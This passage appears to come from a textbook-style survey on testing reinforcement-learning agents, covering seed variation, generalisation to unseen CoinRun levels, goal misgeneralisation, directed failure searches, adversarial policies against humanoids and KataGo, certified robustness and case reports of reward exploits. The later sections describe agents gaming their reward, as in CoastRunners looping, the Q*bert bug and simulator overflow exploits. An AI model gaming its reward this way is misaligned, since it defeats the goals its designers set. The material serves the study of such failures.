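| PPO | 21% | 30% | 39% | 33% |
| SAC | 26% | 32% | 41% | 25% |
| TD-MPC | 42% | 49% | 53% | 11% |
| TD-MPC2 | 39% | 50% | 54% | 17% |

For comparison, the spread never exceeded 5% for networks trained to classify images. TD-MPC's results vary much less than PPO's, but a small spread doesn't mean that training works. On 17 of the 48 tasks, even TD-MPC's near-best run averaged below 200 points out of 1,000.

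Improving an algorithm's scores doesn't necessarily make its results much steadier either. Rainbow, an improved version of deep Q-learning, raised the median score on five Atari games from 21% to 72% of the scale, but the spread only fell from 24% to 21%.

Researchers now measure seed variation much better than they did in 2017, and some algorithms have less of it, but it hasn't gone away. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a single lucky seed isn't evidence. Tanaka and Mahmood's measure leaves out the worst 5% of runs, so a training program that failed in 4% of runs could look perfectly stable.

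For somebody who needs only one good policy, seed variation mostly means doing more training runs. If 30% of runs fail, the chance that ten runs all fail is about six in a million, so they can train ten, keep one that does well, and test it on fresh episodes. Seed variation matters more when a system retrains automatically, say every night on the day's data, because a bad policy may go into use before anybody tests it.

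One good run and one bad run are enough to show that training is unstable, but showing that it is stable takes many more. If 30% of runs fail, a researcher who does five runs has a 17% chance of seeing no failures. The zero-failure bound applies to training runs as it does to episodes. Five successes out of five show, with 99% confidence, only that training fails less than 60% of the time. A hundred out of a hundred lower this bound to 4.5%, but few research groups can do a hundred runs of anything large.

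### Evolved controllers from new starting states

These experiments all use gradient-based algorithms. In neuroevolution, the classic reliability test changes the starting state instead of the random seed. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's two-pole test, NEAT's solutions kept the poles up from an average of 286 of the 625 starting states (46%).

This average covers only controllers that balanced the poles from at least 200 of the 625 starting states. A network that succeeded from its usual starting state but from only 150 of the others was left out, so the average is probably too high for evolved controllers in general. It also doesn't measure how often a controller would succeed in use, because the 625 states are a fixed list and not a sample of where real carts start.

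Some evidence suggests that evolving a network's wiring helps it generalise. Hadjiivanov and Blair, in *Complexity-based speciation and genotype representation for neuroevolution*, describe an earlier two-pole comparison in which networks with evolved wiring and at most two hidden nodes generalised considerably better than networks with a fixed set of ten hidden nodes. But one of the competing methods that generalised about as well as NEAT used fixed wiring, so the advantage isn't dependable.

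### Changing the weights of a finished policy

Another experiment leaves the environment alone and disturbs the network. An evolution strategy doesn't quite maximise the fitness f(w) of a single set of weights. Because it scores only randomly disturbed weights w + σε, it maximises

J(w) = E[f(w + σε)]

which is the average fitness of the networks around w. For example, suppose there is only one weight and σ is 0.02. One good region scores 10 but is only 0.01 wide, and another scores 8 and is 1 wide. Everything else scores 0. A network centred on the narrow region stays inside it after only 20% of disturbances, so its J is about 2. In the middle of the wide region J is 8, and the evolution strategy prefers it. A method that follows the gradient of f itself has no such preference.

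In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested whether this happens in a real network. They trained walking controllers with about 167,000 weights for a simulated humanoid, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. For each method, they took ten independently trained networks that scored about 6,000. They then made 1,000 randomly disturbed copies of each, ran every copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the original's.

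The evolution strategy's networks kept significantly more of their score than the others did. The genetic algorithm's networks kept the least, even when the disturbances were about a ninth as large, the size the algorithm had used for its own mutations. TRPO's networks came in between.

The evolution strategy's advantage seems to come from what it maximises. The result doesn't favour evolution in general, since the genetic algorithm is also an evolutionary method and did worse than the gradient method. The test also suited the evolution strategy, because the disturbances were exactly the size it had trained with. The score uses the median copy, so nearly half the copies could have fallen over without affecting it.

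Tolerance of changed weights helps an engineer who wants to store the weights with fewer digits. Lehman and colleagues suggest that policies with this tolerance might also tolerate noise in the environment, but they leave this open. A frozen policy's weights don't change in use, so the result adds little to a guarantee unless the two kinds of tolerance are connected.

### Unseen levels of the same game

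For a long time, researchers tested agents on the same game levels they had used for training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun so that agents could be trained and tested on different levels. A character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to a coin at the right end. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply of levels is almost endless.

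They trained all agents for the same number of steps, some on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply. They repeated the experiment with five seeds and tested each agent over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small network and by a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, unseen levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, unseen levels |
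|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The agent trained on 100 levels was almost perfect on those levels but failed on a third of new ones. An engineer who compared the small networks by their training scores would choose this one, although it performed worst on new levels. The gap between training and new levels was larger in a maze game that requires memory. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those but only 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

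Several standard techniques reduced overfitting on CoinRun. The most effective was adding randomness during training, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by rewarding it for acting less predictably.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. The researchers also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, roughly as in the standard Atari benchmark. Most of these agents got through the first several levels, which looked like progress, but tests with the levels in random order showed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game.

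These failures are serious but easy to detect. The unseen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so a test on a few hundred new ones reveals the problem, and the statistical bounds apply. A robot in a real building is harder to test because nobody has a program that generates each kind of building as often as the robot would encounter it.

### When the coin moves

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the monsters and reached the right end, but generally ran past the coin.

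Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but behaves as if it were maximising some reward other than the one it trained on. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a recorded run τ:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible policies d

The first sum is the probability of the run if the agent is optimising some reward. The second is its probability if the agent follows an unoptimised policy. The η's weight each reward or policy by how plausible it is beforehand. A policy misgeneralises if it gets low reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher than the second on average. The "goal" is therefore a summary of behaviour, and whether a policy counts as misgeneralising depends partly on the choice of weights. The sums can be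 computed only in very small environments, and Langosco and colleagues did so in a grid world.

More training levels of the same kind would not have solved this. When the coin is always at the right end, "get the coin" and "reach the right end" earn the same reward on every level, so nothing in training favours one over the other. A test on fresh levels wouldn't reveal the difference, because the coin would still be at the end. Repeating the training doesn't help, since Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour with several seeds. The agent could pass every test described so far and still run past the coin if somebody moved it.

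A success rate alone can also hide the problem after the coin has moved. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%, because the coin is often on the way to the right end. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from better dodging, since the trained agent didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it.

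Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that placing the training coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to get the coin wherever it was.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training, and the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

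In another task, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest took one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent benefited from picking up every key. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although most of the extra keys were useless.

Each of these fixes requires somebody to have thought of the difference that matters. Langosco and colleagues noticed that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right, and they needed further experiments to tell the two apart. In their last maze task, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places. When they then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The agent's behaviour depended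 on colour rather than shape, but tests with yellow lines in new places would not have revealed this, because they never separate the two.

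## Deliberate searches for failures

Random test episodes mostly repeat situations that the agent already handles. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using just under 300,000 episodes. A typical trained agent still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A team that tested it for 10,000 episodes would have a 91% chance of seeing no falls. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the team would need more episodes than the training used.

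In a directed search, an engineer chooses what to vary, such as the starting situation, disturbances like gusts of wind, or the behaviour of another agent. A program then uses optimisation to look for values that make the agent being tested fail.

### Learning from weaker agents

Suppose f(x) is the probability that the agent fails when it starts from situation x. An engineer who knew f could run the agent from the situations where f is highest. She could train a network to estimate f from examples of failures, but a good agent fails so rarely that she would have hardly any.

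Uesato and colleagues trained a network to predict failures, using examples from earlier in training, when the agent failed far more often. The network estimates the probability of failure from the starting situation and the stage of training. The search draws many starting situations from the usual distribution, runs the agent only on the one with the highest estimate, and repeats this until the agent fails. Since the situations come from the usual distribution, every failure the search finds could also have happened in an ordinary test.

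They tried this on the humanoid and on a simulated car, where any collision with a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the median number of episodes, across five agents, needed to find one failure.

| Task | Random testing | Failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

The saving in time is smaller because the predictor must be trained first. Including that training, the search was 27 times faster for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid. A simpler method is to rerun the situations in which the agent failed during training. This took about 10,000 episodes to find a failure for a typical humanoid. It found none for one of the five humanoids, which had learned to handle all its old failures but still fell from other positions.

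The predictor also helps to estimate how often the agent fails, through importance sampling. If p(x) is the usual density of starting situations, the best density to sample from is

q(x) ∝ p(x) √f(x)

Relative to how often each position occurs, one that always leads to a fall then gets ten times as many runs as one that leads to a fall 1% of the time. For the humanoid, estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

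This matters when choosing between policies. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 humanoid agents saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of them had never failed, so these tests could not be used to rank them. With the predictor, they picked an agent more than three times as reliable as the one they would have picked by random testing.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions did. If it has a new kind of failure, the predictor may steer the search away from it. Uesato and colleagues checked this for the humanoid by running 20 million random episodes, and the estimates agreed. Nobody can do that check for a physical robot, where needing fewer episodes would be most useful.

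### The most likely way to fail

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most probable failure. A search that can choose every gust of wind will usually find a way to crash an aircraft, but an engineer learns little from a crash that requires a hundred very unlikely gusts in a row.

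The program controls the random events in a simulation, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. Write xₜ for the events at step t. The program looks for a sequence that solves

maximise Σₜ log p(xₜ) subject to the aircraft coming too close

Suppose one sequence leads to a near collision through ten events that each have probability 1 in 10, and another through a single event with probability 1 in 1,000. The sums of the log probabilities are −23.0 and −6.9, so the second sequence scores higher. The program also receives a penalty that depends on the smallest distance between the aircraft, which guides the search before it has found any near collision.

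This makes the search a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward goes up when the tested system fails. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues solved it with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on promising ones. They tested a prototype of ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu. The search found near collisions more often than random simulation, and the ones it found were more probable.

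The prototype looked up its advice in a computed table, but the method needs only a simulator, so it would work equally well with a neural network. The search doesn't prove that its result is the most probable failure, since it examines only a small part of the possible sequences.

### Scoring near misses

Falsification tools look for an input that breaks a property written in temporal logic. They need a score that distinguishes a near miss from a comfortable success. For the property that the pole stays within 12° of vertical, the score of a run is

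ρ = minₜ (12 − |θₜ|)

If the pole's largest lean is 9°, ρ is 3. If its largest lean is 12.5°, ρ is −0.5, and a negative score means that the run breaks the property. When two properties must both hold, the score is the smaller of their two scores.

A common search method is simulated annealing. The program changes the input slightly and runs the system again. If ρ goes down, it keeps the change. If ρ goes up by Δ, it keeps the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), which helps it escape local minima. The temperature T falls as the search goes on. A change that raises ρ by 0.5 has a 61% chance of being kept when T is 1, but less than 1% when T is 0.1.

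Evolutionary search is another common choice. The candidates are starting states and sequences of disturbances, and the fitness is −ρ. Breach, a widely used falsification tool, offers CMA-ES, which Nesti and colleagues used to evolve their pendulum controller. The same program can therefore evolve a controller and then search for situations in which it fails.

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents Synthify, a tool that addresses two practical problems. Running a neural network thousands of times is slow, so Synthify fits one or a few linear controllers to the network's behaviour and uses them in the search instead. The second problem arises when a system must follow several rules at once. In one of the paper's examples, a car must keep its heading within 90° and stay within 2 metres of the centre of the road. If one of these rules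 is much easier to break, a search on the combined score keeps finding violations of that rule and misses violations of the other. Synthify therefore targets one rule at a time, usually the most promising but sometimes a random one.

On eight controllers trained by deep reinforcement learning, Synthify's success rate in finding violations was 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, a leading tool, for the same number of attempts. It also found a single violation 12.8 times faster. Both figures are averages, and Synthify's own developers ran the tests, but the results show that a search can miss violations that a better search would find.

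A near-miss score can also misdirect the search. A controller may let the pole wobble at 11° without ever dropping it, and fail only from a starting state whose neighbours all look safe. The search will then spend its time on the wobble. Novelty search addresses the same problem in deceptive mazes, and similar methods can help here. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search to find settings where agents that play with or against others do badly. It needs no gradients and doesn't require training an opponent.

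### Opponents that never stand up

Freezing a policy makes it possible to prove things about it, but it also lets an opponent treat the policy as part of the environment and learn to beat it by ordinary reinforcement learning.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of the agents. They kept the runner fixed and trained a new blocker for less than 3% as many steps as the runner had trained. The new blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the ordinary one. It lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

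They then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the new blocker. So the new blocker had been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Its unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain those wins, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

The attack didn't always work. In a sumo game, where a fallen robot loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It often beat one of the three agents it played, but did worse than ordinary opponents against the other two. The attack did poorly with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that agents are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of their inputs, which is 24 numbers for the humanoid and 15 for the four-legged robot. Comparing two body types gives only weak evidence for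 this, since four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

Training the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's wins from 87% to about 10%. But a runner trained only this way lost its ability to beat the ordinary blocker, and a runner trained against both lost to the ordinary one in 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first. The new adversaries had to physically trip the runner, though, which is closer to real blocking, so the extra training seems to have removed at least the strangest weakness.

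These runners were worse than people would be at the same games. Perhaps a much better agent would have no such weakness.

### KataGo

Go is a good test of that idea because the best programs are far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with tree search, and the amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

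Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which lost the game under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Because this could be dismissed as a quirk of the rules, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then trained a second adversary against the patched program. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. The table gives the adversary's results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, run without the patch.

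| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on a good home computer. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

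Amateurs easily beat the adversary, but it wins against KataGo because KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups. In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, and the researchers had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position. But one of them, a strong player, learned the method from the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten several other Go programs the same way.

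KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and enthusiasts practised against it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. So these opponents are rare in ordinary use, and ordinary use is poor evidence of how a program will perform once somebody looks for its weaknesses. This matters more for a trading program, whose competitors would profit from its mistakes, than for a warehouse robot.

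### Whether more training closes the gap

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and also tested two other defences. In one, they alternately trained an adversary to beat KataGo and KataGo to beat the adversary, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's.

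| Defence | Attack | Adversary's wins | Program's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training, December 2023 network | New attack without a ring | 91% | 512 |
| Same network | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| Attack positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the last round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Same network | Ring, adversary trained separately | 81% | 512 |
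| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

None of the defences held, although the program was superhuman or at least as good as top humans at most of these settings. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails on large rings. The third defence, which used a transformer, has the same weakness, so convolution can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, since a program that plays only against itself may never encounter a strategy that it wouldn't use. They haven't tested this, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

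Some evidence suggests that more training could work. In the nine-round contest, each new version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries almost every time, given a little search. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, so a faster way to find attacks would allow training against many more of them. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), which studies other two-player games, reports that retraining agents against its adversaries also made them substantially more resilient to adversaries from other algorithms.

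The fairest test of a defence, though, is an adversary trained after the defence is in place. In Go, such adversaries still succeeded with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program in one case, and 26% in another. So far, extra training has increased the compute that attacks need, but it has not stopped them.

### Strength and exploitability

Game theory has a measure for this kind of weakness. The exploitability of a policy π is

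e(π) = max over ρ of u(ρ, π) − v

where u(ρ, π) is what an opponent ρ wins on average against π, and v is what it would win if both sides played perfectly. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so the exploitability is 0.1 per round. In Go, nobody can compute the maximum. Any adversary gives a lower limit on it, and a better adversary may raise that limit.

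Match results don't measure exploitability. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares agents for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Agents that were closely matched against each other were 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. There was only one training run per agent, so the figure could change a lot with another seed.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that instead removes some of the agent's available actions. Its chosen removals did 2.2 times as much damage as random ones in a small poker game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531. Longer training didn't help the agents recover. A robot can lose actions in a similar way when a motor jams. Nobody chooses such faults, so the random figure is the better guide to average damage, while the adversary's figure shows how much worse an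 unlucky fault could be.

### Proofs against altered observations

Researchers studied attacks on an agent's inputs before they studied adversarial opponents. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested such attacks on agents trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games. The attacker makes small changes to the screen image that cause the agent to choose a bad action. Unlike in Go, there are defences with proofs against these attacks, but the proofs only cover changes up to a stated size.

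Take the five-weight cart-pole policy that pushes right when 0.1x + 0.3ẋ + 5θ + θ̇ is above zero. If each of the four readings can be wrong by up to ε, the sum can change by at most

ε (0.1 + 0.3 + 5 + 1) = 6.4ε

When the sum is 0.32, no error smaller than 0.05 can change the push. For a larger network, a verifier computes the corresponding bounds. If these bounds rule out a change to any action in a run, and the environment is deterministic, the attacker can't change the run. But a policy that balances a pole keeps switching between left and right, and the sum is close to zero near each switch, so even a tiny error can change the push there.

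An agent can also use the bounds when it chooses its actions. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lütjens, Everett and How describe an agent that computes the lowest value each action could have, given the possible error in the observation, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. For Atari games, a typical limit on this error is 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used this limit in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) and proved for most of their agents' decisions that no change within it would alter the action.

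A different method covers the whole episode. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Kumar, Levine and Feizi add random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. The noise hides small changes by an attacker. If the agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, it succeeds under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and B is the square root of the sum of the squared changes the attacker makes during the episode. If p is 99%, the guarantee is 91% when B equals σ and 63% when B is twice σ.

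These budgets are small. On a screen of 84 by 84 pixels, changing every pixel by 1/255 in a single frame gives B = 0.33. To guarantee 91% against that one altered frame, σ must also be 0.33, which means adding noise of about a third of the brightness range to every pixel of every frame. Many agents can't play well with that much noise.

The proofs are useful against faulty sensors and attackers who can change an agent's observations only slightly. They don't cover Gleave and colleagues' blocker, which changed the runner's observations far more by lying down, or the adversaries in Go, which only placed stones on the board.

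### When a search finds nothing

A single failure refutes the claim that the agent never fails in that simulator. To refute a claim that failures are rare, the engineer also needs to know how likely the situation in which the agent failed is to occur.

A search that finds no failures is much weaker evidence. The adversary that relied on early passing lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched KataGo. By the zero-failure bound, this shows with 99% confidence that this adversary wins less than 0.5% of such games. The next adversary won all 1,048 of its games against the same patched program when that program played without tree search.

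A search that finds no failures gives a guarantee only if someone shows that it covered every case, or a known share of them. Bak and Tran's backward search covered every case for fast aircraft by dealing with every piece of the collision states. Prashant and Easwaran's limits, computed from sampled runs, cover a share of cases, but they don't hold against an opponent who picks the worst case.

Near-miss scores can provide coverage too, if there is a proven limit on how fast they change. Suppose an engineer tests a pole-balancing controller at 11 starting angles, from −0.05 to 0.05 radians in steps of 0.01, with the other starting numbers at zero. The lowest score is 3°, meaning the pole stayed at least 3° inside the limit in every run. Every angle in the range is within 0.005 radians of a tested one, so if she can prove that the score changes by at most 400° per radian of starting angle,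 it can't drop by more than 2° between tests. The pole then stays at least 1° inside the limit from every starting angle in the range. A policy that switches abruptly between left and right may have no such limit on how fast its score changes, because a tiny change in the starting angle can change a push and everything after it. Without that limit, the 11 successful runs don't guarantee success at the angles in between.

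## Case reports of unintended solutions

Training searches for policies with high scores, and the policy it finds may score well because of a mistake in the scoring rule or the simulator. Researchers have reported many such cases, and in most of them the agent did well on everything its designers had thought to measure.

### Evolved creatures, brakes and programs

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. One comes from Peter Krcah, who evolved creatures built from blocks to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Selecting for this score usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

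Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. Some creatures scored nearly ten times as high, which suggested they were excellent jumpers. When he watched them, he saw that they had heavy heads on long thin poles. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the physics simulator. Its force calculation could overflow, meaning a number too large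 to store wraps round to zero, as 65,536 does in a 16-bit counter. When controllers braked with enormous force, the simulator therefore recorded a force of zero and they got a perfect score.

Charles Ofria was evolving small programs that copy themselves, and he wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster. His system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and the surviving programs stopped copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as in the normal environment. In response, programs evolved that did the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, and a program that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking copying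 rates in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit evolved on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using 100 cells and no clock. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while the tones repeat every 1 or 0.1 millisecond, and many people thought the task was impossible.

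Each candidate heard five bursts of each tone in random order. If iₜ is the output voltage added up over burst t, the fitness was

(1/10) |k₁ Σ iₜ − k₂ Σ iₜ|

where the first sum is over the 1 kHz bursts and the second over the 10 kHz bursts. With both constants set to 1, a circuit that merely connected its input to its output got a small positive score, and the search could not get past it. Thompson therefore chose k₁ and k₂ to give that useless circuit a score of zero.

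After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output. He suspected they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

The circuit was less fragile than later accounts suggest. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10 °C range that occurred during evolution, and that its output briefly flickered to the wrong value outside that range. Lehman and colleagues write that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another circuit in the population was within 0.1% of perfect.

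Unlike the jumpers and the brakes, this circuit did what Thompson wanted. The surprise was how it worked.

### Two games and a motorway

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks with 1.7 million weights on eight Atari games, using a simple evolution strategy with the game's own score as the fitness. In one of the games, Q\*bert, the player hops between platforms and tries to complete one level after another. One policy stopped trying to complete the level. It waited for an enemy to come close and then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed it and died. The points earned an extra life to replace the lost one, so the policy could do this over and over. (Lehman and colleagues write instead that the game failed to count the lost life.)

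Another policy completed the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. Because of a bug, the game didn't move on to the second level. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous record of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues based their descriptions of both behaviours on watching the policies play.

The second exploit was unreliable. The same weights got a low score in 22 of 30 test episodes. The policy's average score of 263,242 is not typical of either the low-scoring or the high-scoring episodes, and somebody who tested it for five episodes would have a 21% chance of never seeing the bug.

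The best-known case from reinforcement learning is the boat-racing game CoastRunners. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but they rewarded it for the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

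DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for progress towards a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the distance covered along the course. A boat that circles back to its starting point then earns bonuses that add up to zero. The game's targets pay out again on every lap.

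In the last case, simulated self-driving cars join a motorway from a ramp. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wanted short commutes but trained the cars to maximise the average speed of all vehicles. Cars controlled by small networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp.

To see why this scores well, suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges and everyone slows to 20 metres a second, the average speed is 20. If it stays on the ramp, the others drive at 25 and the average is 23.75. The passengers on the ramp never arrive, but the score doesn't measure arrivals. Pan and colleagues could detect the problem because they also measured commute time, which the training didn't use.

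### Why training finds these solutions

Training optimises a score in a simulator, both programmed by people. If R is how good a policy really is and g is the error in its score, the measured score is R + g. Choosing the policy with the highest measured score therefore favours a large g as well as a large R.

Suppose that one of a million candidate policies scores 1,000 through a bug and the rest score at most 100. A designer who inspects 100 candidates at random has a one in 10,000 chance of seeing the bug. A program that always keeps the best scorer will keep that policy as soon as it appears. A theorem that training reaches the highest possible score doesn't rule this out, because that score may come from the bug.

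The errors also tend to be largest in states that designers never tried. Karl Sims, in another case from Lehman and colleagues, evolved simulated swimmers, some of which reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, the simple update rule that the cart-pole simulator also uses. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, the energy should stay constant, but each Euler step of length h multiplies it by

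1 + (2πfh)²

where f is the number of bounces per second. With the cart-pole's step of 0.02 seconds, a weight that bounces once every ten seconds gains 0.016% at each step. A weight that bounces five times a second gains 39%. A designer who checked the simulator on slow movements would probably notice nothing wrong, while a creature that twitches fast enough gets free energy.

An exploit is also often easier to find than the intended solution. Falling over, for example, takes less coordination than jumping. These agents do the wrong thing in the same environment they trained in, unlike the CoinRun agents that ran past a moved coin.

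### How common the problem is

These reports are good evidence that exploits happen with very different methods. Many are first-hand, and some come with code or video. But they are poor evidence of how often exploits happen. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers don't submit stories about training runs that went as planned, and the collection gives no count of such runs. Some stories also describe welcome surprises, such as a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows when the researchers asked for a gait in which no foot touched the ground.

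Exploits also often go unreported, because researchers usually correct the scoring function, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. The published record could therefore understate the problem as easily as the anecdotes overstate it.

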